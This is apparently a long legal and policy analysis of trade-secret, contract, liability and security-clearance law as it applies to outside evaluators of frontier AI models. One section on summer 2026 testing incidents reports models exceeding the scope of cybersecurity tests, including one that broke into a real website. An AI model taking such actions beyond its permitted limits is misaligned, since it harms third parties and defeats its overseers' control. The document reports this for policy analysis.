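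Evaluation results are harder to classify, because the evaluator produces them and may well own them unless a contract provides otherwise. They may also fail the requirement that a trade secret have economic value because it is secret. A test showing that a promising technique fails has such value, since it would save a rival months of work. A transcript in which a model lies to its testers would embarrass the developer, but a competitor could build little with it. The developer might argue that a rival's sales team would profit from the transcript, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

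The existence of an unreleased model can also qualify as a trade secret, since a rival might change its own launch plans on hearing of it. Developers treat unreleased products this way. In October 2026 OpenAI alleged that a former employee had taken confidential files about one to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. But a developer may never learn who leaked this kind of secret. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court stopped Apple from forcing the publishers of news websites, or their email provider, to reveal who had given the sites details of an unreleased product.

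### Why access needs an NDA

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. If a developer shows a training method to a visiting professor without an NDA, the professor may be free to repeat it. If the developer sues a rival years later for stealing the method in an unrelated incident, the rival could also cite the visit as evidence that the company hadn't kept it secret. The developer might persuade a court that the professor knew the conversation was confidential, and one careless disclosure doesn't necessarily end protection, but it would be unwise to rely on either argument.

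The NDA also has to fit the way people share information. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a company had described its technology in meetings under an NDA that protected spoken disclosures only if the company confirmed them in writing within 20 days. It didn't, and the Federal Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that it had lost its trade-secret protection. Embedded evaluators learn much from talking to engineers, so a developer that used such a clause could lose protection by failing to confirm those conversations in writing.

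Companies use signed agreements as evidence when they sue. Beck Reed Riden reports that xAI attached its employees' confidentiality agreements to a complaint against OpenAI. xAI also described how it limited access to code, monitored unusual downloads and required departing staff to sign certificates.

Outsiders who want deep access should therefore expect to sign an NDA, and an evaluator who refuses to sign any is asking the developer to put its property at risk. But trade-secret law only justifies requiring the evaluator to keep actual trade secrets confidential. A developer that also wants a veto over publication, or confidentiality for every unfavourable finding, needs another justification.

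### Civil remedies

An injunction is usually the most valuable remedy, because a judge can grant one before the secret spreads. Under the DTSA, a judge can restrain both actual and threatened misappropriation. The judge can't forbid someone to take a job, and can attach conditions to the job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows.

Damages cover the owner's actual loss plus any gain to the defendant that the loss doesn't already reflect. The court can instead set a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can also award the owner's legal fees and exemplary damages of up to twice the compensation. A defendant who caused a $10 million loss could then owe $30 million plus those fees.

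The DTSA also allows a judge to order a seizure without warning the defendant, for instance if an evaluator has copied weights to a laptop and is about to leave the country. The developer has to show extraordinary circumstances, including that the defendant would evade an ordinary order. The court must normally hold a hearing within seven days, and a developer that obtains a wrongful seizure can owe damages.

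A defendant can recover legal fees if the developer sued in bad faith, which gives evaluators a little protection against retaliatory lawsuits. Beck Reed Riden calls such awards rare and notes that the Ninth Circuit reversed one in 2019 because a claim's lack of merit doesn't prove an improper motive.

### Criminal offences

Federal prosecutors can bring two main charges, with these maximum penalties for each count:

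| Offence | Intent prosecutors must prove | Maximum for a person | Maximum fine for an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, 18 U.S.C. 1831 | intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years and $5 million | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
| Theft of trade secrets, 18 U.S.C. 1832 | intending economic benefit for someone other than the owner, and intending or knowing that the owner will suffer harm | 10 years and, ordinarily, $250,000 | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

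The theft offence clearly covers an evaluator who sells a training method to a rival, but it is hard to apply to one who gives a journalist a safety finding and expects nobody to profit. The second evaluator could still face a civil suit, because the immunity for confidential reports to officials doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

British civil law protects trade secrets in much the same way, but English courts held in *Oxford v Moss* (1979) that information isn't property a person can steal. The case concerned a student who had obtained an exam paper in advance. The National Security Act 2023 made it an offence to obtain or disclose trade secrets, with up to 14 years in prison, but only where the conduct is linked to a foreign power. An evaluator in London who passed a training method to a private competitor might commit a crime in the process, such as unauthorised computer access,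 but the disclosure alone would usually be a civil matter.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account over about a year from May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan.

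Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024 and later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty of all fourteen, a verdict that FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) treated as a milestone. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts but upheld the theft convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

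Chhabria had refused to dismiss the espionage charges before trial, ruling that a foreign government needn't have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. The charges later failed because prosecutors didn't prove intent. Ding had told investors about Chinese government policy and applied to a government talent programme, but Chhabria thought this suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

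On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine conflict. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

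The seven remaining counts carried up to ten years each, far more than the sentence imposed. Other defendants have received longer sentences. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on missile-detection technology, received 46 months for a single count of theft, according to the US Department of Justice.

Google was slow to discover the theft. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from company files into a notes app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google found the uploads in its logs only at the end of December 2023, about nineteen months after they began. It searched the logs because it had learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says Google detected and reported the theft, which is true but gives the company too much credit.

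Once Google looked, the logs made the copying easy to prove. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The jury still convicted him, because the theft offence requires an intention to benefit someone else, even if the plan fails. Evaluators who copied files while working on a developer's own machines would leave a similar trail, but talking to a rival would not leave one.

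### xAI against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI's lawsuits show how much harder it is to prove a case against the company that might have received a secret. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares. It accused Li of uploading its entire source code to a personal account. The complaint also says that Li deleted logs, renamed files and then admitted the taking in a handwritten document, with a criminal defence lawyer present, as PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* recounts. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Konduparty (2026).

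Within a week, Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over devices and accounts for a forensic search. It also barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li.

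A California court could impose the ban on Li, even though the state rarely enforces non-compete terms, because there was evidence that Li still had files and the ban was due to end once they were gone. A court would have much less reason to impose the same ban on an evaluator who had copied nothing, because nobody can confirm that a memory has been deleted.

The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, which complicated the civil case. Li invoked the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, and Lin allowed Li to do so question by question. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) still described xAI's claims against Li as allegations in June.

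xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, claiming that it had encouraged new hires to bring secrets with them. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI itself did. She allowed xAI to amend its complaint but refused it six more months to investigate, saying it should have done that before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

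On June 15, Lin dismissed the amended complaint too, this time without permission to try again. She held that asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging theft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that xAI gave notice of appeal on July 13 and that OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees the same day.

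Beck Reed Riden notes the irony that the order against Li kept xAI's code away from OpenAI but also kept Li from starting work there, so xAI had no basis for saying that OpenAI had used anything Li took. For a developer, that is still a good result, since containing a leak is worth more than a claim for damages. The dismissal did not resolve whether Li took the code.

### Loyalty, skill and moves to rivals

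An employee owes the developer a duty of loyalty while employed and normally can't work for a rival at the same time. Embedded evaluators owe that duty to their own employer. If METR works for both Anthropic and OpenAI, it doesn't breach a duty of loyalty to either, so a developer that wants exclusivity has to get it by contract.

After leaving a company, an employee may use general skill and knowledge anywhere, but not the former employer's trade secrets. Likewise, an evaluator who has become better at spotting gaps in monitoring may use that skill at the next company, but may not describe the particular gap at the last one. This distinction is hard to draw in practice, because a person who has seen a method work can't easily tell how much of a later idea came from it.

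Some American courts bar people from taking a new job on the theory that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. California courts rejected this "inevitable disclosure" doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would create a non-compete term the employee never signed.

California also bans actual non-compete terms. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state supreme court applied this ban, Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code, even to narrow restraints on former employees. Since 2024, state law has also prohibited employers from including such terms in employment contracts. If Anthropic insisted that METR make its staff promise not to join a rival, METR, as the employer, would break the law by complying.

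The state supreme court confirmed the more lenient reasonableness test for contracts between businesses in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), but a restriction can still be too broad to enforce. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), an appeals court refused to enforce a contract term that barred a consulting firm's client from hiring the firm's staff, partly because the term covered people who had never worked for that client.

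A cooling-off period for evaluators could take several forms:

| Form | Likely result in California |
|---|---|
| The evaluator promises not to join a rival developer for a year | Void |
| The evaluator's organisation promises not to assign that person to a rival for six months | Enforceable if reasonable, but the person can resign and join the rival |
| The organisation keeps the person on its payroll, doing other work, for six months | Valid while the person chooses to stay |
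| Developers agree among themselves not to hire one another's evaluators | Probably void, and a serious antitrust risk |
| Congress imposes a cooling-off period by statute | Valid, because federal law overrides state law |

English courts, by contrast, can enforce a non-compete against an individual if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest. A ban of a few months on joining a direct rival would have a fair chance of being enforced against an evaluator who had seen training methods.

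### Whether evaluators could be safer than employees

In a GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators under strong enough restrictions could in some respects pose less risk of transferring intellectual property than employees, who may be able to move directly to a competitor. This argument counts against withholding access.

Outside researchers can fairly be compared with employees. Suppose an Anthropic engineer and a METR evaluator learn the same training method. In California, both could start work at OpenAI within days, and both would have to keep the method secret. The engineer probably knows many other methods after years of building models, while the evaluator has spent a few weeks studying the company's monitoring.

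The restrictions are the weaker part of the argument. Charnock and colleagues rely partly on cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a competitor, the kind of restriction California is least likely to enforce. They cite as precedents a rule that bars certain senior US bank examiners from taking paid work from a bank they supervised for a year afterwards, and a similar rule for senior auditors who move to a client. Those rules keep an examiner from going easy on a future employer, but they don't stop one from joining a rival bank, which is the kind of move that would carry secrets to a competitor. Congress also imposed them by law, whereas a developer can rely only on its contracts.

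When an organisation also serves a developer's rivals, the developer could reduce the risk by asking it to use separate teams, although a small organisation may not have enough specialists to do so.

GovAI's claim is therefore plausible for evaluators who see a narrow part of the company and whose organisation keeps them off rivals' projects for a while. It is much less convincing for someone who has had employee-like access for a year and then goes straight to work in a competitor's office, as an employee or evaluator.

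### Inference, coincidence and memory

Under the DTSA, reverse engineering and independent discovery aren't improper means. A customer who works out a model's internal width from its public outputs, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's models, probably hasn't misappropriated a secret. But in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to extract a large part of an insurance-quote database could be improper even though anyone could look up individual quotes. A developer could make a similar argument against someone who sends a model millions of queries to train an imitation.

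An evaluator who makes the same inference from an unreleased model's confidential outputs is in a weaker legal position, because publishing the result could be misappropriation even if making the inference was part of the job.

Independent discovery is a complete defence for a rival that develops the same training method on its own. The defence is harder for evaluators to use, because many do their own research. An evaluator who had spent a year developing a monitoring technique, and then saw something similar at a developer, would have to show that their idea came first. Evaluators should therefore deposit a dated record of their unpublished work with a lawyer before access begins, which would cost little and protect both sides.

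Memorising a trade secret, rather than taking documents, is no defence to misappropriation. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Washington Supreme Court held that a former employee could misappropriate a client list held only in memory, and other courts have taken the same view. As with damages for breach of an NDA, it is hard to prove that a rival's improvement came from the secret.

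Plaintiffs in simpler cases have done this indirectly. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving company persuaded a federal court in California that a competitor founded by its former chief executive had used its code. Its expert testified that nobody could have independently built what the competitor demonstrated ten weeks after a key employee left. In another case, the defendant's software contained the same bugs as the plaintiff's. Beck Reed Riden doubts that such signs will be easy to find in AI cases, because companies release new capabilities constantly and even a model's builders can't fully explain what produced them. Trade-secret law therefore protects remembered training methods least in practice, although the statute fully covers them.

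### A defendant who has left the country

The DTSA and the criminal offences apply to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if any act that furthered the offence took place in the United States. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court let Motorola recover damages for a Chinese company's worldwide radio sales because the company had promoted the radios at American trade shows. These laws would clearly cover an evaluator who copied files in San Francisco and sold them in Shanghai.

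That evaluator may be hard to catch. According to prosecutors, Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer accused of stealing self-driving technology, told FBI agents in June 2018 that he had no travel plans and flew to China that night. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024, but the FBI searched his home the day before. If he had been detected a few days later, prosecutors might have been able to indict him but not try him.

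An evaluator who returned to Britain would be easier to pursue, because the developer could sue there and the United States could seek extradition for conduct that is also a crime under British law.

The US government can use sanctions where courts can't reach. In October 2026 it sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities in the network of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, under a 2023 law on trade-secret theft. Americans may no longer invest in or buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). That could hurt an investment firm that wants American money, but it would matter much less to a lone researcher who already has the files and a buyer at home.

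## What the researcher's institution is liable for

If an evaluator leaves the country with a developer's secrets, the developer may be unable to sue the evaluator, but it can usually still sue the evaluator's employer, which also tends to have more money.

### How liability reaches an employer

An AI company's surest way to hold a researcher's employer liable is through the employer's own contract with the company. If METR promises Anthropic that its staff will keep information secret and one of them doesn't, METR has broken its promise, whatever the person's motive. Some contracts require less, such as reasonable care in choosing and supervising staff. Under such a contract, an employer that took that care owes nothing if a rogue employee leaks. The contract matters most when a leak is accidental, because a court may not treat an honest mistake as misappropriation.

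Without such a promise, the developer has to rely on vicarious liability, the rule that employers answer for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This rule covers carelessness at work fairly easily but often doesn't cover deliberate leaks. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, had given an internal auditor payroll data to pass on to its outside auditors, and he put the data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons wasn't vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business.

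American courts disagree about whether an employer is vicariously liable when an employee steals trade secrets. Some federal judges in California have allowed such claims, but the Indiana Supreme Court rejected them in *Infinity Products v. Quandt* (2004), holding that the state's statute requires the employer itself to have known, or had reason to know, of the theft. An employer that learns of the theft and uses the secret anyway is liable in its own right.

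An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, often including the cost of lawsuits by third parties. It matters when an evaluator's mistake harms a third party, who then sues the developer. Commercial contracts often cap each side's total liability, for instance at a year's fees, but set a higher cap or none for breaches of confidentiality, so an evaluator's general cap may not apply to leaks. No liability clause from the autumn 2026 agreements appears to be public.

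Insurance can pay for some accidents, but many policies exclude trade-secret claims or liabilities that the policyholder took on only by contract. California law stops insurers from covering a policyholder's own wilful acts, though they can cover an employer's liability for wilful acts by an employee. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harms. A developer that demands $10 million of insurance should therefore read the policy's exclusions before relying on the coverage.

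Contracts can also require specific security measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body for frontier developers, says that assessors must show they can handle privileged access before they receive it. Charnock and colleagues suggest two-factor authentication, session limits and rules for storing evaluators' notes or placing them in escrow with a neutral third party. Precise rules make a breach easier to prove, because a developer can show that a laptop lacked encryption far more easily than that the evaluator was careless in general.

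### What a university can sign

Professors generally can't sign research contracts for their universities. At the University of California, the Regents, who govern the university, delegate that authority down to designated contract officers. Stanford also reserves it for authorised offices. If only a professor signs a developer's contract, it probably binds the professor but not the university.

An agreement that a researcher signs personally can also hurt the university. Mark Holodniy, a Stanford researcher, visited the biotech company Cetus to learn a laboratory technique and signed its visitor confidentiality agreement. The agreement also transferred any resulting inventions to Cetus. Stanford later sued Roche, which had bought the relevant Cetus business, over patents on an HIV test, and lost in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011). Holodniy had only promised to transfer his rights to Stanford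 in the future, while the Cetus agreement transferred them immediately. University lawyers therefore have good reason to read whatever a developer asks a visiting academic to sign.

Universities also limit a sponsor's control over publication. Stanford's policy on openness in research allows delays of up to 90 days so that a sponsor can comment on a draft or file for patents. The University of California's contracting manual also protects the freedom to publish. Neither policy fits well with the veto in OpenAI's 2025 tester terms.

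Export law gives universities another reason to refuse sponsors a veto over publication. Research that its authors are free to publish generally falls outside the Export Administration Regulations. It stays outside if a sponsor only checks drafts for its own proprietary information, but a right to block publication can end the exemption. If the technology is controlled, the university might then need a licence before some of its foreign students could join the project.

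An academic can sometimes avoid these rules by working for the developer as a private consultant. The university then makes no commitments to the developer, so the developer can recover damages only from the academic's own assets.

Many state universities can't freely indemnify a developer. A standing order of the University of California's Regents restricts agreements that make the university liable for the conduct of people other than its own staff, students and the like. Public universities in Texas typically agree to indemnify only as far as state law permits, and the state constitution's limits on public debt may rule out indemnity entirely. Private universities have more freedom but commonly refuse to indemnify research sponsors.

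### Suing a state university

State sovereign immunity generally prevents private parties from suing a state without its consent. Under the Eleventh Amendment, it also protects "arms of the state" from damages claims in federal court, and many public universities qualify.

A developer might have a dispute with an academic evaluator like the one in the District of Maryland's *Medsense, LLC v. University System of Maryland et al* (2019). MedSense, a sensor company, alleged that two professors had revealed its trade secrets in five journal articles. One of its contracts with the university required that the company receive a copy of each paper 30 days before submission, so it could check for its confidential information. The court dismissed the claims against the university because the DTSA doesn't clearly remove the states' immunity. At least one earlier federal decision had also refused to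 let a contractor use the DTSA against a state, according to Orrick's *Are State Governments Immune From Suit For Misappropriation Of Trade Secrets?* (2019).

A contract clause naming the federal court didn't help MedSense, because only MedSense had agreed to it. Better drafting might not have helped either, because only the legislature can waive Maryland's immunity. MedSense could still sue for breach of contract in state court if an official with authority had signed the written contract. The professors were immune for what they did in their official roles. The court also dismissed the claims against them as individuals, but let MedSense try again if it could show that they had acted outside their jobs.

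Some states let people sue them for wrongs such as trade-secret theft, but the amount they can recover may be small. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Georgia appellate court finds no immunity for state entity* (2019) reports that a Georgia appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim against the University of Georgia under the state's Tort Claims Act. That act generally limits one claimant to $1 million for a single incident. Maryland's equivalent limit is $400,000.

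In March 2026 the US Supreme Court made it harder for some public bodies to claim a state's immunity. It held unanimously that New Jersey's public transport corporation isn't an arm of the state (SCOTUSblog's *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation* (2026)). Within weeks, a federal judge in New York relied on that ruling to reject the corporation's immunity defense in a lawsuit that included trade-secret claims, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Recalibrates Sovereign Immunity for State-Created Entities* (2026) warns that public universities may also lose immunity if they are separate corporations with the usual corporate powers and the state isn't formally liable for judgments against them.

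The Ninth Circuit's *Nilsen v. University of Washington* (2026) shows that some state universities will keep their sovereign immunity. The case concerned civil rights, but the court applied the same arm-of-the-state test used for other claims. It gave most weight to whether state law makes the university a separate legal body, less to whether the state must pay the university's judgments, and least to how much the state controls it. The University of Washington qualified as an arm of the state, partly because current state law doesn't set it up as a corporation. The University of California may be more exposed to lawsuits. Under California's constitution, its Regents are a corporation that can sue and be sued, although courts have long treated the university as an arm of the state.

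Even if a university is immune from suit, a developer may sue a state official for an order against future violations of federal law. A judge might therefore block a second article even if nobody has to pay damages for the first. The university would probably reply that the DTSA exempts otherwise lawful activity by state bodies.

### Four institutions compared

| Institution | Who signs | Limits on publication it will accept | Indemnity | What a developer could collect |
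|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small evaluation nonprofit | its director | negotiable, but it needs to publish to do its job | can promise one but may be unable to pay | its assets and any insurance that applies |
| Large audit firm | an authorised partner or executive | strict confidentiality, as in its other work | negotiable, usually with a cap | potentially hundreds of millions of dollars, up to the cap |
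| Private university | its contracts office | a short review, no veto | usually refuses | large sums in principle, though donors restrict much of the endowment |
| US state university | an officer with delegated authority | a short review, no veto | restricted by state law | contract damages in state court; little or nothing in federal court if immune |

A large firm's worldwide revenue overstates what a developer could collect from it. The big accounting networks consist of separate national firms, so a developer that wins a judgment against the American firm can't automatically collect from the British one.

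### A $2 billion leak

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator leaks a training method and the developer loses $2 billion. The evaluator's employer, a small nonprofit, has $20 million in assets and insurance combined. If the developer wins its case and collects the full $20 million, it recovers 1% of its loss.

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders. Once a possible judgment exceeds everything the nonprofit has, increasing it further adds no deterrence. If the contract's damages clause rose from $100 million to $5 billion, the developer could still collect only the nonprofit's $20 million.

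The economist Steven Shavell analysed the effect on safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An organisation that can lose only its own assets will, if it considers money alone, take precautions as though the harm were no larger than those assets. Suppose the nonprofit could spend $500,000 on security and cut the chance of a leak from 2% to 1%. The expected savings would be:

- for the developer, 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million
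- for the nonprofit, 0.01 × $20 million = $200,000

The security is worth forty times as much to the developer as it costs, but the nonprofit would lose $300,000 by buying it. Insurance can weaken the nonprofit's incentive further. If an insurer covers $15 million of the $20 million, the nonprofit's expected saving falls to $50,000, unless the insurer requires the security or lowers the premium in return. The simplest solution is for the developer to pay, for example by supplying the computers, as Anthropic does for METR's team.

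An evaluation group also has reasons to be careful besides legal liability. After a serious leak, it could lose access to every developer, its reputation and future contracts. In the example, the $500,000 becomes worth spending once a leak would cost the nonprofit $50 million in total, so it would have to value these other losses at $30 million. That is plausible for an organisation like METR, which could do little of its present work without developers' trust. The loss would matter much less to a university, because only a small part of its work depends on one laboratory's access to AI models.

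Large firms depend on trust too. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over destroying documents about its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, long after its clients had left. The case is extreme, but it shows that a firm can lose far more from a scandal than from a damages award.

An employee can pay even less than a small nonprofit. An engineer with $2 million in savings could cover 0.1% of a $2 billion loss. If ordinary carelessness caused the leak, a California employer normally can't deduct the loss from the engineer's wages. Anthony Levandowski, an unusually wealthy engineer who had left Google and later joined Uber, filed for bankruptcy in March 2020 after a court confirmed that he owed Google $179 million. He reported assets between $50 million and $100 million.

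Outsiders are therefore at least as financially bound as employees. The nonprofit in the example could pay ten times as much as the engineer, but an evaluator who leaks may have no more savings than the engineer and may care less about a debt that falls on their employer.

### The testing incidents of summer 2026

On August 4, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which its models had gone beyond the limits of outside partners' cybersecurity tests.

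The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one of the tests. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it uses such conditions to find out what models could do for an attacker. AISI had told the models which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet, and it thinks this omission may have contributed to what happened. Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models.

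Irregular, a private testing firm, was responsible for the test environment in the other incident. It meant to keep the test offline, but a misconfiguration allowed internet access. A model then broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of the test's fictional target. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular attributed incidents with Anthropic's and Meta's models to the same fault. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, so it is less clear that the firm alone was at fault in Anthropic's case.

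On August 4, OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and weakened safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring and reporting, but it announced no new requirements for testers. Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that it had made these changes and could resume most of the work.

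Both incidents that OpenAI disclosed harmed other people's systems, and neither was a reported leak of OpenAI's secrets. An indemnity could therefore determine who ultimately pays. If the owner of the website sued OpenAI, for example, OpenAI's contract with Irregular might let it recover the cost from Irregular.

### Accidents, theft and who could afford to evaluate

Liability is better suited to accidents than to theft. The organisation that might have to pay for a misconfigured test can also check the configuration, and insurers are more willing to cover mistakes than theft. A thief acts against the employer's wishes, has already accepted the risk of personal ruin, and often falls outside the employer's vicarious liability. Making the employer pay for theft still gives it a reason to vet staff and restrict their access, but beyond some point the employer can do little more to stop a determined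 insider.

Even for accidents, each party should be liable for what it controls. An evaluator who works on a developer's laptop, in the developer's office and under its monitoring can prevent only some kinds of leak, so it makes little sense for the evaluator's employer to insure against a flaw in the developer's network. A tester that builds its own environment, as Irregular did, has a much weaker argument that someone else should pay.

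Very strict terms could drive small evaluators away. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors could face liability far out of proportion to their fees and might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where independent scrutiny is most useful. A developer that demands unlimited indemnities and $500 million of insurance would have mostly large firms to choose from. Such terms might also discourage careful small organisations more than reckless ones, since an organisation that doesn't expect to survive a lawsuit has little reason to refuse any terms.

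A large firm could take the main contract and hire specialists as subcontractors, an arrangement *Frontier AI Auditing* supports. The lead firm would be responsible for the whole assessment and could pass security duties down to the specialists. This would keep small groups involved, but the lead firm would want control over their work in return for the risk. It might also have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the developer. Accenture, for instance, earns money by helping clients adopt AI.

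German auditing law offers another model. It caps an auditor's liability at €16 million for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company, but sets no cap for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. AI developers could write a similar cap into their contracts without waiting for legislation. The evaluator's employer would owe no more for an accident than the amount of insurance it can realistically buy, but the cap would not apply if its leaders ignored agreed security rules or knew about a theft. The developer would then bear most of the cost of a catastrophic accident, as it already does when one of its own engineers causes it.

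## Security clearances and other models of vetted access

Contracts and insurance recover little of the loss from a catastrophic leak. Governments have the same problem with military secrets, and they deal with it mainly by vetting and monitoring the people who see those secrets. They usually do this through security clearances, which are official decisions that a person may receive classified information. According to *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, 3.7 million people in the United States had clearances at the end of fiscal year 2023. The system therefore already handles far more people than AI evaluation is ever likely to need.

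### How an American clearance works

Individuals can't apply for a security clearance themselves. According to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a federal agency or approved contractor has to sponsor them for a particular job. An AI researcher therefore can't get a clearance in advance to reassure developers.

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86. It asks where they have lived and worked for about the past ten years, and about their relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. Investigators then check the answers against police, credit and other records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours and former colleagues. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test.

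Next, an official called an adjudicator weighs the results against the 13 guidelines in a government directive called SEAD 4. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Most problems don't automatically disqualify an applicant. The adjudicator considers how serious and how recent they are and what the applicant has done about them, but must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. An applicant who works for a contractor can get written reasons for a refusal and a hearing before an administrative judge.

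Before seeing anything classified, the person signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the government. Its duties last for life unless the government releases the person in writing. The person also gives up in advance any money earned from an unauthorised disclosure.

A security clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. Under the need-to-know rule, whoever holds the information must also decide that the person's task requires it. A cleared engineer working on submarines, for example, has no right to read classified files about satellites.

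The government used to reinvestigate people about every five years. It now relies mostly on continuous vetting, in which automated checks flag events such as an arrest or a new debt, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). A person has to investigate each alert, and the number of pending investigations tripled in one quarter of 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000. About 984,000 of the people enrolled work in industry. ClearanceJobs reports that their employers complain that an unresolved alert can keep someone from moving to a new project, with no reliable date for settling it.

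### Clearing an organisation

A contractor also needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the organisation for a genuine classified task. The organisation must exist under US law, sign a security agreement with the government and disclose foreign ownership, control or influence. Its most senior manager and its security officers need personal clearances, and it has to run a programme for detecting insider threats.

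This is a heavy burden for an evaluation nonprofit with a few dozen staff. Foreign donors or board members might require special arrangements, and a group that exists only under British law couldn't qualify. Individuals have an easier route, since a cleared contractor can sponsor a self-employed consultant without a second organisation needing clearance. A developer with classified contracts could sponsor an evaluator this way, but only for work on those contracts, and the evaluator's access would depend on the company being evaluated.

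Only US citizens can hold an ordinary clearance. In rare cases, a non-citizen can get a Limited Access Authorization if they have unusual expertise that a classified contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret, excludes several categories such as intelligence information, and covers only what the government could release to the person's own country.

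### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs gives the latest average times for people in industry who are applying for the first time:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

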